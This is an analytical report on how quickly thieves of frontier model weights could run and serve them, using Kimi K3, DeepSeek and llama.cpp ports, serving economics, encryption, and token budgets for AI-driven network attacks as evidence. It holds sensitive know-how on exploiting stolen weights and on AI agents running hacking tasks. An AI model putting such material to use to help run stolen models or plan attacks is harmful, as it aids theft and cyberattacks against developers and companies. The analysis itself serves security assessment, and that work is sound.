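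The header contains little information about operations that have no weights of their own. An activation function, the fixed formula a layer applies to its intermediate results, usually has no array in the file. The most common methods of position encoding, which represent each token's place in the text, usually don't either. Normalization, which rescales numbers between steps, usually leaves an array of scaling factors but not the exact formula. The prompt format isn't in the weights.

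The shapes of arrays can also mislead. One kind of array in K3 has 128 entries, but the model uses only the first 96. GrEarl worked out which entries to keep from the number of attention heads, which Moonshot AI had published.

Some file formats preserve more of the design. The trading firm Jane Street published a small neural network as a puzzle and asked people to work out what it computed. According to Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the file was a saved PyTorch model, so loading it gave solvers the layers in order. One student saw at once that the network hadn't been trained, because its weights were whole numbers. A frontier model's weights don't provide such an easy clue, and a file that holds only arrays doesn't include the order of operations.

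### Person-months or millions of person-years

In the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, the original poster wondered whether thieves who stole an unreleased frontier model with no public documentation would end up with an "inferior bizarro model" if they tried out different designs.

One person who replied was fairly optimistic about the thieves' chances. The thieves could learn a lot from the names, sizes and order of the arrays. If every layer used the same standard activation function, trying the known ones wouldn't take long, and language models tolerate errors so well that even a wrong one might work. But the same person doubted that pure trial and error could recover a whole frontier model, since just ten unknown details with four options each allow about a million combinations.

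The simple version of this plan would have failed on K3, which uses a new activation function called SiTU. SiTU is built from two older formulas, but it wouldn't have been on a list of standard functions before Moonshot AI described it.

Another reply estimated that the work would take from "many person-months" to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contains. Most of that time would go into reinventing algorithms. It cited Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which took a fair amount of effort to get working properly even though outsiders had a paper and a faulty implementation to start from.

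The upper end of that range is too high for any real model. A company with 5,000 employees would need 200 years to put in a million person-years, and someone who has the finished weights knows more than the people who had to invent the design. The lower end is plausible for a model with a few unfamiliar parts, but Gemma is weak evidence for it because the reply leaves out how long that work took.

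The second reply and a later one also questioned the premise, because anyone who can take the weights can probably take at least part of the code, and the architecture is then not too hard to figure out. That may matter more than either time estimate. For K3, Moonshot AI's settings file contained all but one of the settings GrEarl needed for the conversion, and the last was a default value in the accompanying code. A thief who copied the 1.56 TB of weights without those small files would have made the job much harder for everyone who later tried to run the model.

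However, later recipients get only what the thief passes on. A thief who sells the weights might hold back the code to charge for it separately, and one who posts them in a hurry might not think to include it.

### How long public ports take

The closest public evidence is how long volunteers take to write the code llama.cpp needs to run a new open-weight model. They usually write it in a branch, a separate copy of the program, and then ask the project's maintainers to merge it into the official version.

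| Model | Design | Weights released | Branch in public use or review | In the official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Familiar | July 2025 | By July 14, 2025 | July 15, 2025 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Familiar, with an added image part | Late January 2026 | Unknown | By February 12, 2026 |
| Qwen3-Next | New | September 2025 | Unknown | By early February 2026 |
| Kimi Linear | New | October 2025 | By February 2, 2026 | Between February 3 and 12, 2026 |
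| Kimi K3 | New, but related to Kimi Linear | July 27, 2026 | By July 28, 2026 | By September 8, 2026 |

Several of these dates are only the latest possible ones, as is the date for DeepSeek's V4 models, which also have an unusual kind of attention. According to Daily News' *llama.cpp b10228 Released with Support for DeepSeek-V4 MTP and DSpark*, llama.cpp was gaining methods to speed up these models by about August 2, 2026, so it could presumably run them by then.

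Adding support for Kimi K2 took two weeks at most. *Model : Add support for Kimi-K2* (gabriellarson, 2025) lists changes mainly to the tokenizer and the prompt format. The network needed little more than a higher limit on the number of experts. So even with a familiar design, much of the work went into parts that a thief with only the weights wouldn't have.

The later K2 models were even easier to run for anyone who already ran K2. Handy AI's *Model Drop* notes that Moonshot AI kept the same basic design, so operators could swap in the new weights. Most of the work listed for K2.5 in the llama.cpp release notes concerns images. A closed developer that reuses a design in this way gives up some protection, because outsiders who can run one stolen model can run its successors as soon as someone steals those too.

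Porting Kimi Linear to llama.cpp took more than three months. Kimi Linear, a much smaller model than K3, introduced Kimi Delta Attention, the method that lets most of K3's layers store a fixed amount of data. According to the llama.cpp notes, the port's developers replaced chip-specific code with general operations and borrowed from the earlier work on Qwen3-Next.

Only part of that time went into understanding the model. *UPSTREAM PR #18755*, a copy of the proposal posted by loci-dev, includes the developer's comment that it should be easier to review than an earlier attempt because it changes 18 files instead of 51. Several later changes only tidy spacing. A thief doesn't need approval from llama.cpp's maintainers, so the first working branch is a better measure of the delay than the official merge. Volunteers also work in their spare time, and a paid team could go faster.

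But all of these volunteers had help that a thief might lack. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explained in April 2026 how he studies a new one. Companies' technical papers have become less detailed, so he checks the settings file and the reference code because, he says, working code "doesn't lie" (Raschka 2026). The recipient of a stolen private model may have neither the paper nor the code.

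### The Kimi K3 port

Moonshot AI named Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals in its launch post of July 16, 2026, eleven days before anyone could download the weights. Neither was a surprise by then. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) calls the model "essentially a scaled-up production version" of Kimi Linear. The llama.cpp branch for K3 came from Piotr Wilkin, who had also contributed to the Kimi Linear port.

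The makers of software for data centers had an even bigger head start. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3's design departs from convention in almost every place where serving software has built-in assumptions. SGLang could still run K3 on launch day because its developers had worked with Moonshot AI and Nvidia. vLLM's preview of its own K3 support (2026) explains that launch-day support usually depends on the model's developers sharing details early and letting others test the real weights.

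The user who ran GrEarl's build on eight rented B200s used Wilkin's branch and reported the results on July 28, the day after the release. After several rounds of repair, the model gave coherent answers, followed instructions and wrote correctly formed requests to outside tools. It also found a fact hidden in 26,000 tokens of text.

GrEarl's first upload had four faults, any of which would have stopped it from loading:

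- 668 array names were longer than llama.cpp allows.
- The first file lacked the model's settings and vocabulary.
- The files recorded the number of arrays in the wrong way.
- Arrays from the image part were mixed in with the text model.

GrEarl had to regenerate every file. Anyone could find the rules these files broke by reading llama.cpp's source code, but the missing settings and vocabulary had to come from Moonshot AI. The uploader of *K3-Stuff* had similar trouble with a small helper model for K3, and had to rename arrays and add vocabulary entries before llama.cpp accepted it.

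The prompt format was harder. Most open models come with a template for laying out a conversation, but Moonshot AI had supplied K3's format only as a program. A developer called Xenova wrote a template, and GrEarl adapted it to llama.cpp and found that its output exactly matched that of Moonshot AI's program in all 28 test cases, including long conversations and tool use. A recipient without the program could have guessed a format but would have had nothing to check it against.

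Wilkin's branch also lacked code to interpret K3's replies. llama.cpp could label the text of an answer as the model's reasoning and leave raw formatting marks in it, so a chat program could show an empty answer. The user who reported this problem also wrote a fix.

Atomic Chat later got past the branch's crash on computers without a GPU. Its own version of the program ran a roughly 590 GB build on a server with a 64-core processor and 1.5 TB of memory. It produced 1.8 tokens per second, so a 500-word answer would take about six minutes. Unsloth described another modified version in its guide to Moonshot AI's K3. It added support for images and quadrupled an internal limit that had caused failures when the program processed many tokens at once.

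Reusing earlier text causes a different problem. Programs usually save their work on a long prompt so they don't have to repeat it when the next request starts with the same text. With ordinary attention, the program can simply discard the data for any tokens it no longer needs. Only 24 of K3's 93 layers store data this way. The other 69 keep a running summary that, as LMSYS notes, overwrites itself in place. If a program reuses the summary after the text has changed, its answer will be corrupted by text that is no longer there. To prevent this, the program has to save a copy of the summary at the right point and go back to it. Daily News' *llama.cpp Release b10853 Adds Recurrent-State Rollback Support for Kimi-K3* shows that the official program could do this by about September 8.

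### Errors that don't stop the model

A mistake about a model's design can go unnoticed because it may not cause a crash or stop a file from loading. A *Kimi K3 GGUF* page on Hugging Face describes such a mistake in SparkInfer, a separate program for running K3 on several machines. The program loaded the shared experts and other parts of the model into memory but skipped them for every token, without giving an error. The page's author could tell from K3's published design that those parts should have been running, and had fixed the mistake by August 11, two weeks after the weights came out.

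Even people experienced in porting models make smaller mistakes. While adding Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 to llama.cpp in May 2026, AesSedai (2026) accidentally dropped a scaling factor from the attention calculation when combining two versions of the code, and later restored it. Someone with only the weights might not know that the factor existed.

Such a recipient could still tell a badly broken model from a working one by measuring its perplexity on ordinary text, which doesn't require the developer's code. Atomic Chat got a score of 1.61 for a 3-bit build of K3 and notes that a broken build would score in the tens or hundreds. But a recipient who didn't know the original model's score wouldn't notice that their copy's was slightly worse, and the lost ability might show only in long or difficult tasks. The recipient could therefore end up with the "inferior bizarro model" described in the forum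 thread.

Moonshot AI's published files helped most with errors of this kind. They supplied the settings, the unused array entries, the method for combining Attention Residuals and a reference for the prompt format. They couldn't prevent the crash when running without a GPU or the overly long names, which came from llama.cpp. A thief's engineers would have llama.cpp's source code to help with those, as the volunteers did.

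K3's one-day port is therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to port a secret design with several new parts. Kimi Linear is a better guide, and porting it took more than three months even though its design was published. Even a three-month delay would matter to some recipients, because it would use up about half of closed models' lead over open-weight ones in hacking.

Only the first group to get the model working faces the whole delay, because its solution could spread to others, as happened with Tencent's Hy3 model. Official llama.cpp support for Hy3 began with code from an outsider's modified version, according to NewReleases' *model*, and the llama.cpp developers kept one of the outsider's naming choices so that files already in circulation would still work.

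### How much AI coding agents help

An AI agent that can read llama.cpp's code, write a port and test it repeatedly should shorten this work, but the public record of ports doesn't yet show by how much.

Some 2026 ports were very fast. By July 28, gavamedia's *deltafin* offered a separate program for running K3 on a single Mac, and by July 31, sqliteai's *waste*, the engine that later ran K3 on a 64 GB laptop, was online. Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged "mlx"*, describes using someone else's port to run MiniMax-H3, which generates short videos with sound, on a MacBook two days after the model's release. These projects may well have used coding agents, but their speed alone doesn't prove it, since Gerganov got the first LLaMA running in an evening in 2023.

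Comparing Kimi Linear's three months with K3's single day doesn't settle the question either. Coding agents improved between February and July, but by July porters also had the Kimi Linear code to build on, and K3 attracted far more interest. Moonshot AI's own claims suggest a real effect, since it lists writing compilers and speeding up GPU code among K3's strengths, and a port requires similar skills.

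AI might also help people read the weights. *64 posts tagged "qwen"* (Willison, 2026) discusses a November 2026 paper by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab, who found that frontier models, especially GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and change a model's raw weights when they are written out as text. Willison repeated one of their examples using a 27-billion-parameter model on a laptop. The models interpreted this way must be tiny, because even K3 can read only a million tokens at once, and its own weights would fill that space 2.8 million times at one token per weight. The skill could still help an agent understand an unfamiliar design one small piece at a time.

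A stolen model can't help with porting its own code until it runs. For that work, its recipients could use a commercial model, whose developer might notice, or run K3 on their own machines. Open-weight models strong enough to do the porting reduce the protection that a private design gives closed models.

### What a developer could do to widen the gap

A developer could store its weights in an unusual number format or give the arrays meaningless names, but neither is likely to stop a thief for long. Moonshot AI released K3's experts only in MXFP4, and Atomic Chat converted them all to a common 8-bit format before making smaller builds. This was easy because the format was public, and a secret one would take longer to work out. But the developer's own programs have to decode the format whenever they load the model, so anyone who gets those programs can decode it too. Meaningless names would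 also make the model harder for the developer's own engineers to fix.

An unusual design is more of an obstacle, but developers choose designs to make models better or cheaper, and they share some of their ideas. Public tools also support more designs each month. Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026) lists Qwen4-35B-A3B and Amazon-FMR among the models that llama.cpp added on December 4. Recipients would have much less code to write if a secret design were made mostly of parts that llama.cpp already handles.

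Forensics research suggests that a copy of the code can help someone run a customized model without its developer. *Achieving Zen Combining Mathematical and Programmatic Deep Learning Model Representations for Attribution* (2026) describes ZEN, a tool for investigators who recover a customized AI system and have no help from its maker. ZEN finds the model's closest public relative, identifies the code that is new and writes patches that make the model usable again. In tests on 21 models, including Llama 3, it matched every customized model to the right relative. This result doesn't apply to someone who has only the weights, because ZEN works from the system's code. The method also depends on the model having a public relative.

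Encryption offers much stronger protection. With confidential computing, which RAND recommends for protecting weights, a developer can keep the files encrypted and release the key only to approved chips, which must first prove that they are genuine and run approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area. Someone who copies the encrypted files can't read them without the key, no matter how much memory or skill they have.

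This works only while the key and the decrypted weights stay secret. A thief who gets the key, or finds a flaw that exposes the weights while the model runs, can save an ordinary copy. Anyone who receives that copy can use it on any suitable machine, and changing the key afterward won't stop them. Encryption can keep stolen weights unusable, but it doesn't make a decrypted copy harder to run or pass on. Only the model's size and the secrecy of its code and design can then slow later recipients.

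### A blind test of secret designs

An open-weight developer with a new design could measure how much protection the design gives before its next release. It could give one team only the weights, another the weights and the settings file, and a third the full code, and record how long each takes to match the original model's perplexity and its scores on long tasks. Running the test with and without coding agents would show how much the agents help.

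If the team with only the weights succeeded within two weeks, a private design would barely delay a capable recipient. If it still had a clearly worse model after six months, open-weight models would probably catch up before most recipients could make good use of the stolen one. Closed developers could run the same test on a retired model. They could also say whether they normally store checkpoints with the code and settings needed to run them, since a thief who finds them together may not need to reconstruct the design.

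## Whether outsiders can match the developer's speed and cost

A port that gives correct answers can still be slow and expensive. Most people who ran K3 on home computers or a single rented server used it for one person at a time. A developer serves thousands of people at once on shared machines, which makes each token far cheaper but requires much more software.

### Why busy servers are cheaper per token

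A developer handles many requests together, in a batch, so that each weight the accelerators fetch from memory serves every request that needs it.

K3's figures show how much this saves. For each token, K3 reads 111 GB of weights that every token needs, plus 16 of the 896 experts in each layer, or one in 56. All the experts together take up about 1,458 GB. If B requests each get their next token in the same step, and the tokens pick their experts at random, then:

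GB read per step ≈ 111 + 1,458 × (1 − (55/56)^B)

The part in the outer brackets is the share of experts that at least one of the tokens needs.

| Requests at once | Share of experts in use | GB read per step | GB read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 137 | 137 |
| 8 | 13% | 307 | 38 |
| 64 | 68% | 1,109 | 17 |
| 256 | 99% | 1,555 | 6.1 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 1,569 | 1.5 |

Serving 64 requests at once cuts the reading per token only to an eighth in K3, rather than the sixty-fourth it would be in a model without experts, because different tokens need different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) likewise concludes that DeepSeek's models need many more users than an ordinary model to reach the same economy of scale. The formula leaves out the data that each request stores about its own text. The chips have to read this data too, and requests mostly can't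 share it.

Actual savings are therefore smaller but still large. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account by the small hosting company umans.ai, gives speeds for two servers with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators each. Each request had a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 1,000. A single request ran at 64.9 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, the servers produced 1,163 tokens per second in total, and each user got at least 32 tokens per second.

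According to the company, a B300 rents for about 1.4 times as much as a B200. If a server with eight B200s costs $100 an hour, as assumed earlier, the two B300 servers would cost $280 an hour. A million tokens of output would then cost about $1,200 if the servers handled one request at a time, and about $67 if they handled 64 at once.

### Separate machines for prompts and answers

Processing a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating an answer depends mostly on memory speed. When one server does both, each new prompt interrupts the answers already in progress. On a single B300 server, umans.ai at first saw pauses of up to 22 seconds between two tokens of an answer. It cut the longest pause to 1.26 seconds by processing prompts in pieces alongside the answers.

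Large services go further and use separate machines to read prompts and write answers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system in which a machine that writes answers first reserves memory for the request. Another machine then reads the prompt, computes the data the model needs to continue from it, and sends that data over a fast network to the first machine, which writes the answer.

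Engineers can also arrange the model differently for each job. To process prompts with K3, LMSYS divided the model's 93 layers among eight accelerators, each of which held about 12 layers and passed its results to the next. This arrangement could process 1.45 to 1.72 times as many prompt tokens as having all the accelerators work on each layer together. It does not help with a single request, because seven of the eight accelerators would be idle at any moment.

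### The advice to use 64 accelerators

Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for efficiency. vLLM lists a minimum of eight B300s or 16 B200s for the released weights.

The efficiency comes from spreading the experts across more accelerators. With eight accelerators, each holds 112 of the 896 experts in every layer, which take up about 182 GB of a B300's 288 GB. With 64, each holds 14 experts, or about 23 GB, which leaves much more memory for users' conversations. Each expert also receives tokens from many more requests, so the chip does more computation for each weight it reads.

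When a model is spread across many accelerators, they have to send tokens to one another in every layer. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, explain why this favors Nvidia's largest systems. The NVL72 connects 72 accelerators through one fast network, while an ordinary server has fast links among only eight and must use a slower network to reach the rest. A recipient of a stolen model who rents eight ordinary servers gets 64 accelerators, but without the fast network that makes it worthwhile to spread the model across all of them.

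Popular experts also slow serving, because the whole group of accelerators has to wait for the busiest one. DeepSeek's load balancer copies those experts onto less busy accelerators. In LMSYS's tests on a DeepSeek model, this made reading prompts 1.5 times as fast and writing answers 2.5 times as fast. The tests may overstate the gains, since LMSYS planned the placement using the same kind of text it then tested on.

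### Reusing prompts

Prefix caching, which saves the work done on earlier text, is especially useful for coding agents because they resend the whole conversation at each step.

Moonshot AI reports that more than 90 percent of input tokens in coding work come from this cache. It charges $0.30 per million cached tokens and $3 per million new ones, so with 90 percent cached, the average input price is $0.57 per million. A recipient doesn't need customers to benefit from this, because a single agent working on a long job repeatedly takes its own earlier text as input.

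According to vLLM, prefix caching was the hardest part to build for K3, because 69 of the model's layers keep a running summary of the text and the server can only resume from a saved copy of it. By LMSYS's figures, each copy takes up 54 MB on every accelerator in a group of eight, as much as the other layers need for 2,000 tokens.

Saving a summary of the text every few tokens would fill the memory, so vLLM originally saved them thousands of tokens apart. Two requests could then share almost their whole prompt and reuse none of it, because the shared text ended between two saved points. The new version can save a summary between those points, and it gives each new request its own copy to change. It keeps the summaries saved where prompts end, since an agent's next request usually starts with the same text. It can also wait until a passage appears a second time before saving its summary.

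### How much help the K3 software had

Caching was one of many parts of vLLM that needed work. vLLM's developers also needed new code for both unusual components, programs to write prompts and interpret replies, and a fast way to run K3's activation function on 4-bit experts. Without that last addition, vLLM would have used a slower method.

Moonshot AI shared the design before releasing the weights and contributed the first version of the model and caching code. Nvidia wrote fast code for both unusual components, and AMD prepared a version for its own chips. A few hosting companies, approved by Moonshot AI and vLLM's developers, tested the software before anyone else could download the model. vLLM's developers had asked for a gap between the announcement and the release of the weights so that they could work with a finished model.

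Some of the tuning would have been possible without Moonshot AI. LMSYS's first working version of K3 generated 44 tokens per second for one user, and 15 rounds of improvements raised that to 113. Code from Nvidia accounted for about 10 tokens per second of the gain. Most of the rest came from general techniques, such as combining small operations and reducing the time the chips spent waiting for one another. After Moonshot AI published its fast attention code, an independent programmer improved it for Nvidia's H100, and vLLM's developers adapted those improvements to newer chips within a day.

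DeepSeek V4 gives an idea of how long such tuning takes. PyTorch reports that SGLang could run the model at its release in April 2026, but that the best setup in June produced five times as many tokens per accelerator as the April setup at the same speed per user. Part of that gain came from speculative decoding, which the April setup lacked. Without it, throughput per accelerator about doubled, at a slightly lower speed per user.

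Without the developer's help, a recipient would probably need weeks or months of tuning after getting the model running. AI could shorten this. Moonshot AI reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's GPU code optimization.

Errors may be harder to deal with than low speed. While speeding up K3, LMSYS used a slightly different formula for one step. The answers still looked right, but the model's running summary drifted from the correct values. LMSYS had a correct version to compare it with. A recipient of a stolen model could at least check its scores against those the developer has published, as vLLM did with K3. On GPQA Diamond, vLLM's copy scored 93.9 percent, compared with 93.5 percent in Moonshot AI's own tests.

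### Serving K3 without a partnership

Hosting companies didn't need Moonshot AI's help to offer K3 once the free software was public. umans.ai had no partnership or early information, and it offered K3 to its customers on the first day. DigitalOcean had help from Moonshot AI, Nvidia, AMD and others, but *Under the Hood* (Dieu and Murthy, 2026) reports that launching K3 that day still took work from several teams.

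The first setup umans.ai tried wasn't good enough for a business. Two servers with eight B200s each gave users 50 to 64 tokens per second but could reliably handle only two coding agents at a time. With four or eight agents, the memory filled up and the work stopped. Dividing the model differently across the same 16 accelerators made room for about 150 conversations of 150,000 tokens each. After a week of testing, umans.ai chose the B300s, which produced about three times as many tokens per accelerator, and opened the service to everyone on August 1.

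The company also tested speculative decoding, in which a small helper model drafts tokens for the main model to check. K3 doesn't come with a helper, so Inferact and RadixArk, companies founded by the developers of vLLM and SGLang, each trained one. LMSYS reports that SGLang's version raised speed for one user from 113 to 423 tokens per second. But when umans.ai ran eight agents at once, it lowered total output by 27 percent, because K3 spent time checking drafts that it mostly rejected. A recipient working alone could therefore gain more from this method than a busy service, if someone had trained a helper for the stolen model.

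This case shows that a small team can serve a near-frontier model within a day using public software. It doesn't show how long the team would have taken to write that software, much of which depended on Moonshot AI's help. The same is true of K3.1 Pro, which adds another kind of attention to K3's design. vLLM also supported that model on the day of its release.

### Rebuilding DeepSeek's serving system

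The closest test of whether outsiders can rebuild a developer's serving system took place in 2025. DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models with private software, then published a description of it, which Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* dates to March 1. On May 5, 65 days later, the SGLang team announced that it had nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput, using 96 H100s in 12 servers.

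According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, DeepSeek's system generated 168 billion tokens in one day on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. At $2 an hour per chip, the day cost $87,072, which implies about 1,800 chips. If the whole cost is assigned to output, a million output tokens cost 52 cents, about a tenth of RAND's estimate.

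The table compares tokens per second for each server of eight accelerators. DeepSeek's own tests are the fairest comparison, because its live service had to handle uneven demand. The figures for reading prompts exclude cached text. With that text included, DeepSeek's live service processed 73,700 input tokens per second.

| Job | DeepSeek, live service | DeepSeek, tests | SGLang, tests |
|---|---|---|---|
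| Reading prompts | 32,206 | 62,713 | 50,302 |
| Writing answers | 14,800 | 18,598 | 17,373 |

SGLang was 20 percent slower at reading prompts and 7 percent slower at writing answers than DeepSeek's system was in the company's own tests. The writing result is partly simulated because DeepSeek used a form of speculative decoding that SGLang could not yet fully combine with its other methods. The SGLang team imitated the extra work and assumed that the model would accept 70 percent of the drafted tokens. Without this simulation, SGLang wrote 22,282 tokens per second, but each request had only about half as much text.

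SGLang's users would also have waited longer. Answers took 2 to 5 seconds to start, then arrived at about 10 tokens per second, half the speed DeepSeek reported for its live service. The team also tested reading prompts and generating answers separately, each time assuming the other would cause no delays.

LMSYS put the cost at 20 cents per million output tokens. This works out to $2 an hour per accelerator for the servers that generate answers, and it leaves out the servers that process prompts. DeepSeek's live service, counted the same way, cost about 30 cents per million. The outsiders had caught up with DeepSeek on cost alone, though in a test with shorter texts.

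SGLang had a great deal of help from DeepSeek, however. In the last week of February, DeepSeek published its load balancer and data on how it overlapped calculation with communication, among other things. SGLang used the load balancer and two more of DeepSeek's programs, one for sending tokens between experts and one for fast matrix arithmetic. It also copied DeepSeek's method of splitting each batch in two, so that calculation for one half could overlap with communication for the other.

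SGLang's older method gives a rough idea of how fast the team's system would have run without those tools. On the same hardware, it generated answers at about a fifth of the new speed and processed prompts at about a third. The actual slowdown from working without DeepSeek's help would probably have been smaller, because the team could have invented some of the improvements itself.

Later outsiders could reuse these methods. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes using them to run Kimi K2 on 128 Nvidia H200s by July 20, 2025. vLLM has its own version, which reached 2,200 tokens per second per H200 on DeepSeek's models. A recipient in 2026 would start with all of this, so a closed developer's advantage is whatever it has invented beyond the public methods, and nobody outside those companies knows how large that advantage is.

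### Moving to other chips

A recipient may not have the kind of chips the model was built for. DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, shows how much a model's performance depends on the software for the chips it runs on. Nvidia's accelerators ran it well on release day with vLLM or SGLang. On AMD's MI355X, Shan and colleagues got only 1 to 2 tokens per second for each user.

AMD's software could not yet handle the 4-bit format of the model's experts, so it ran a larger 8-bit version. Many steps also used slow, general-purpose code. AMD's engineers replaced that code piece by piece and increased throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days. They write fast code for public models as part of their job, but a thief couldn't ask them to do the same for a stolen one.

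Even Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, produced invalid text from V4 Pro for more than a week. Part of its code was set to 4,096 numbers per token, which is correct for V4 Flash, the smaller version of the model, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch but did not correct the code, and the program ran without crashing. Shan and colleagues eventually found the cause and fixed it. A recipient working in secret would have fewer people looking for such a mistake.

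Huawei's chips did better than AMD's. Shan and colleagues report that Huawei's chips ran V4 with optimized code from the first day, and that DeepSeek used them for part of its own service. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 a year earlier, only Nvidia's chips worked on the first day. TrendForce reports that several other Chinese chipmakers also supported V4 immediately, whereas non-Nvidia chips had typically lagged by months.

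But Huawei had help that a thief wouldn't get. DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Huawei's chips, and Huawei credited the results to the two companies working closely together before the release, according to the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek still expected limited throughput until the second half of 2026, when it would have more of Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips. Fortune (2026) reports that V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens at launch and that DeepSeek expected to lower the price as Huawei made more chips. So even with good software, a state relying on Huawei could run short of hardware. One version of the Ascend 950 has 128 GB of memory, according to Epoch AI, and it would take at least 13 of them just to hold K3.

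Most of these difficulties came from moving a model away from Nvidia's chips. A recipient whose stolen model had run on Google's TPUs could move it to Nvidia's chips, which free software supports best. They would need to rewrite any code that came with the weights, but they could use public tools for most of the work.

### How large the penalty is

The figures so far suggest very different penalties for different recipients. They overlap, so multiplying them together would exaggerate the total.

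| Comparison | Extra cost per token |
|---|---|
| Public copy of a well-documented system against the original (LMSYS, DeepSeek V3) | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| First working version against a tuned one, for one user (LMSYS, K3) | 2.5 times |
| Small provider's first week against the best public result (*Kimi K3 from day zero*) | About 4 times |
| One request at a time against 64 (*Kimi K3 from day zero*) | 18 times |
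| First day on poorly supported chips against day 26 (Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek V4) | More than 100 times |

The fourfold figure is a rough estimate. With prompts and answers both counted, umans.ai's two B300 servers processed about 670 tokens per second per accelerator, while LMSYS reported 2,633. LMSYS may have used a different mix of prompts and answers. It also used Nvidia's more tightly connected GB300 systems and chose the setting with the highest total throughput, while umans.ai kept every user above 32 tokens per second.

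A fourfold penalty could use up most of the profit from selling access to a stolen model, which supports Banerjee's argument that the developer would win on price. But a recipient who wants the model's output for their own purposes doesn't have to compete on price, as long as they find the output worth what it costs them.

That cost may not be far above the market price. At the rent assumed above, $17.50 an hour for each B300, each of umans.ai's requests would cost 6.7 cents with the servers fully busy. Moonshot AI would charge about 4 cents for the same tokens if none of the prompt came from its cache. If each B300 rented for about $10 an hour, umans.ai's cost would match that price. Moonshot AI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

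A recipient also doesn't need customers to fill a batch. Someone who gives 64 agents different parts of a job, or has one model try 64 approaches to the same problem, gets much of the saving a commercial service gets from 64 users. The full eighteenfold penalty applies only to people who need one answer at a time, as when each step in a long series depends on the last. They would pay more per token, but the total for a short job could still be small.

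### Figures developers could publish

DeepSeek has published how many tokens per second it gets from each accelerator for V3 and R1, but no closed developer has done the same. One such figure for a current model, with the length of the prompts and answers, would show how far behind the public tools are. Moonshot AI could also publish this figure for K3, so that its speed could be compared directly with that of vLLM and SGLang running the same weights.

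Isolating the effect of the developer's help would take an experiment. A team could try to serve K3 using only the weights, Moonshot AI's basic code and the last version of vLLM from before the model's announcement. Comparing the team's throughput after a day, a week and a month with the throughput achieved with Moonshot AI's help would show how much that help matters. Repeating the test on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips would show how much the gap depends on hardware. If the gap were twofold after a month, commercial resale of a stolen model would still be possible. A tenfold gap would probably rule out resale, but people with smaller jobs could still use the model themselves.

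## How much output harmful use needs, and who can produce it

The single Mac that ran a pruned K3 at 3 tokens per second can generate about 260,000 tokens a day. The 16 accelerators that gave one user 118 tokens per second can generate about 10 million, and the laptop that loads K3's experts from its drive can generate about 28,000. Whether that is enough depends on the task. One good answer may be enough for someone who wants advice, but breaking into a company's network requires a model that can work for hours on its own.

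### Token budgets for real tasks

The most useful measurements come from *More compute, more capability*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). For each of 78 hacking puzzles and 211 programming jobs, it compares the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any AI agent used to solve the task. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. When the human time grows tenfold, the token count grows roughly five- to tenfold.

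These round figures aren't quite consistent. An expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network in which K3 got about halfway, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At the same rate, a 40-hour week would take 60 million tokens, far short of billions, so the estimate for long jobs could easily be off by a factor of ten.

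The same model is also more capable with a larger token budget. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they could do tasks that take a person about 14 hours. About 8 percent of AISI's hacking puzzles needed 10 million tokens or more. A recipient whose machine is too slow to use that many tokens therefore gets less hacking capability from the same weights.

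### Most of the tokens are input

These budgets count every token the model processes, including the conversation an agent resends at each step. Prefix caching avoids most of the work of reprocessing that conversation, so a slow machine spends much of its time generating new text.

Prices allow a rough estimate of the share of tokens that are output. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attack run with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19. At the model's launch price of $3.48 per million output tokens, that would buy only 340,000 output tokens, even if all the input were free. DeepSeek expected to lower the price later, but even at a fifth of the launch price, output could have made up at most 1.7 percent of the run's tokens.

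The table assumes 2 percent for the two network attacks. The largest budget comes from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), in which Claude Mythos Preview wrote a billion tokens while improving an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

| Task | Output tokens | At 3 tokens per second | At 118 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with reasoning (assumed length) | 5,000 | 28 minutes | 42 seconds |
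| The Last Ones, smallest successful budget | 600,000 | 2.3 days | 1.4 hours |
| A 100-million-token attack run | 2 million | 7.7 days | 4.7 hours |
| Attack on weakened AES | 1 billion | 10.6 years | 98 days |

Reading the input takes extra time. If the program can reuse nine tenths of it, the smallest successful run at The Last Ones leaves about 2.9 million tokens to process, which would add 17 hours on the Mac and about 25 days on the laptop.

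So the Mac could get through the budget for a network attack in about three days. But nobody has shown that a K3 with a quarter of its experts missing can carry out such an attack. A slow attack also gives the victim more time to notice. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so the tests don't show how much the extra time would matter.

### When a few thousand tokens are enough

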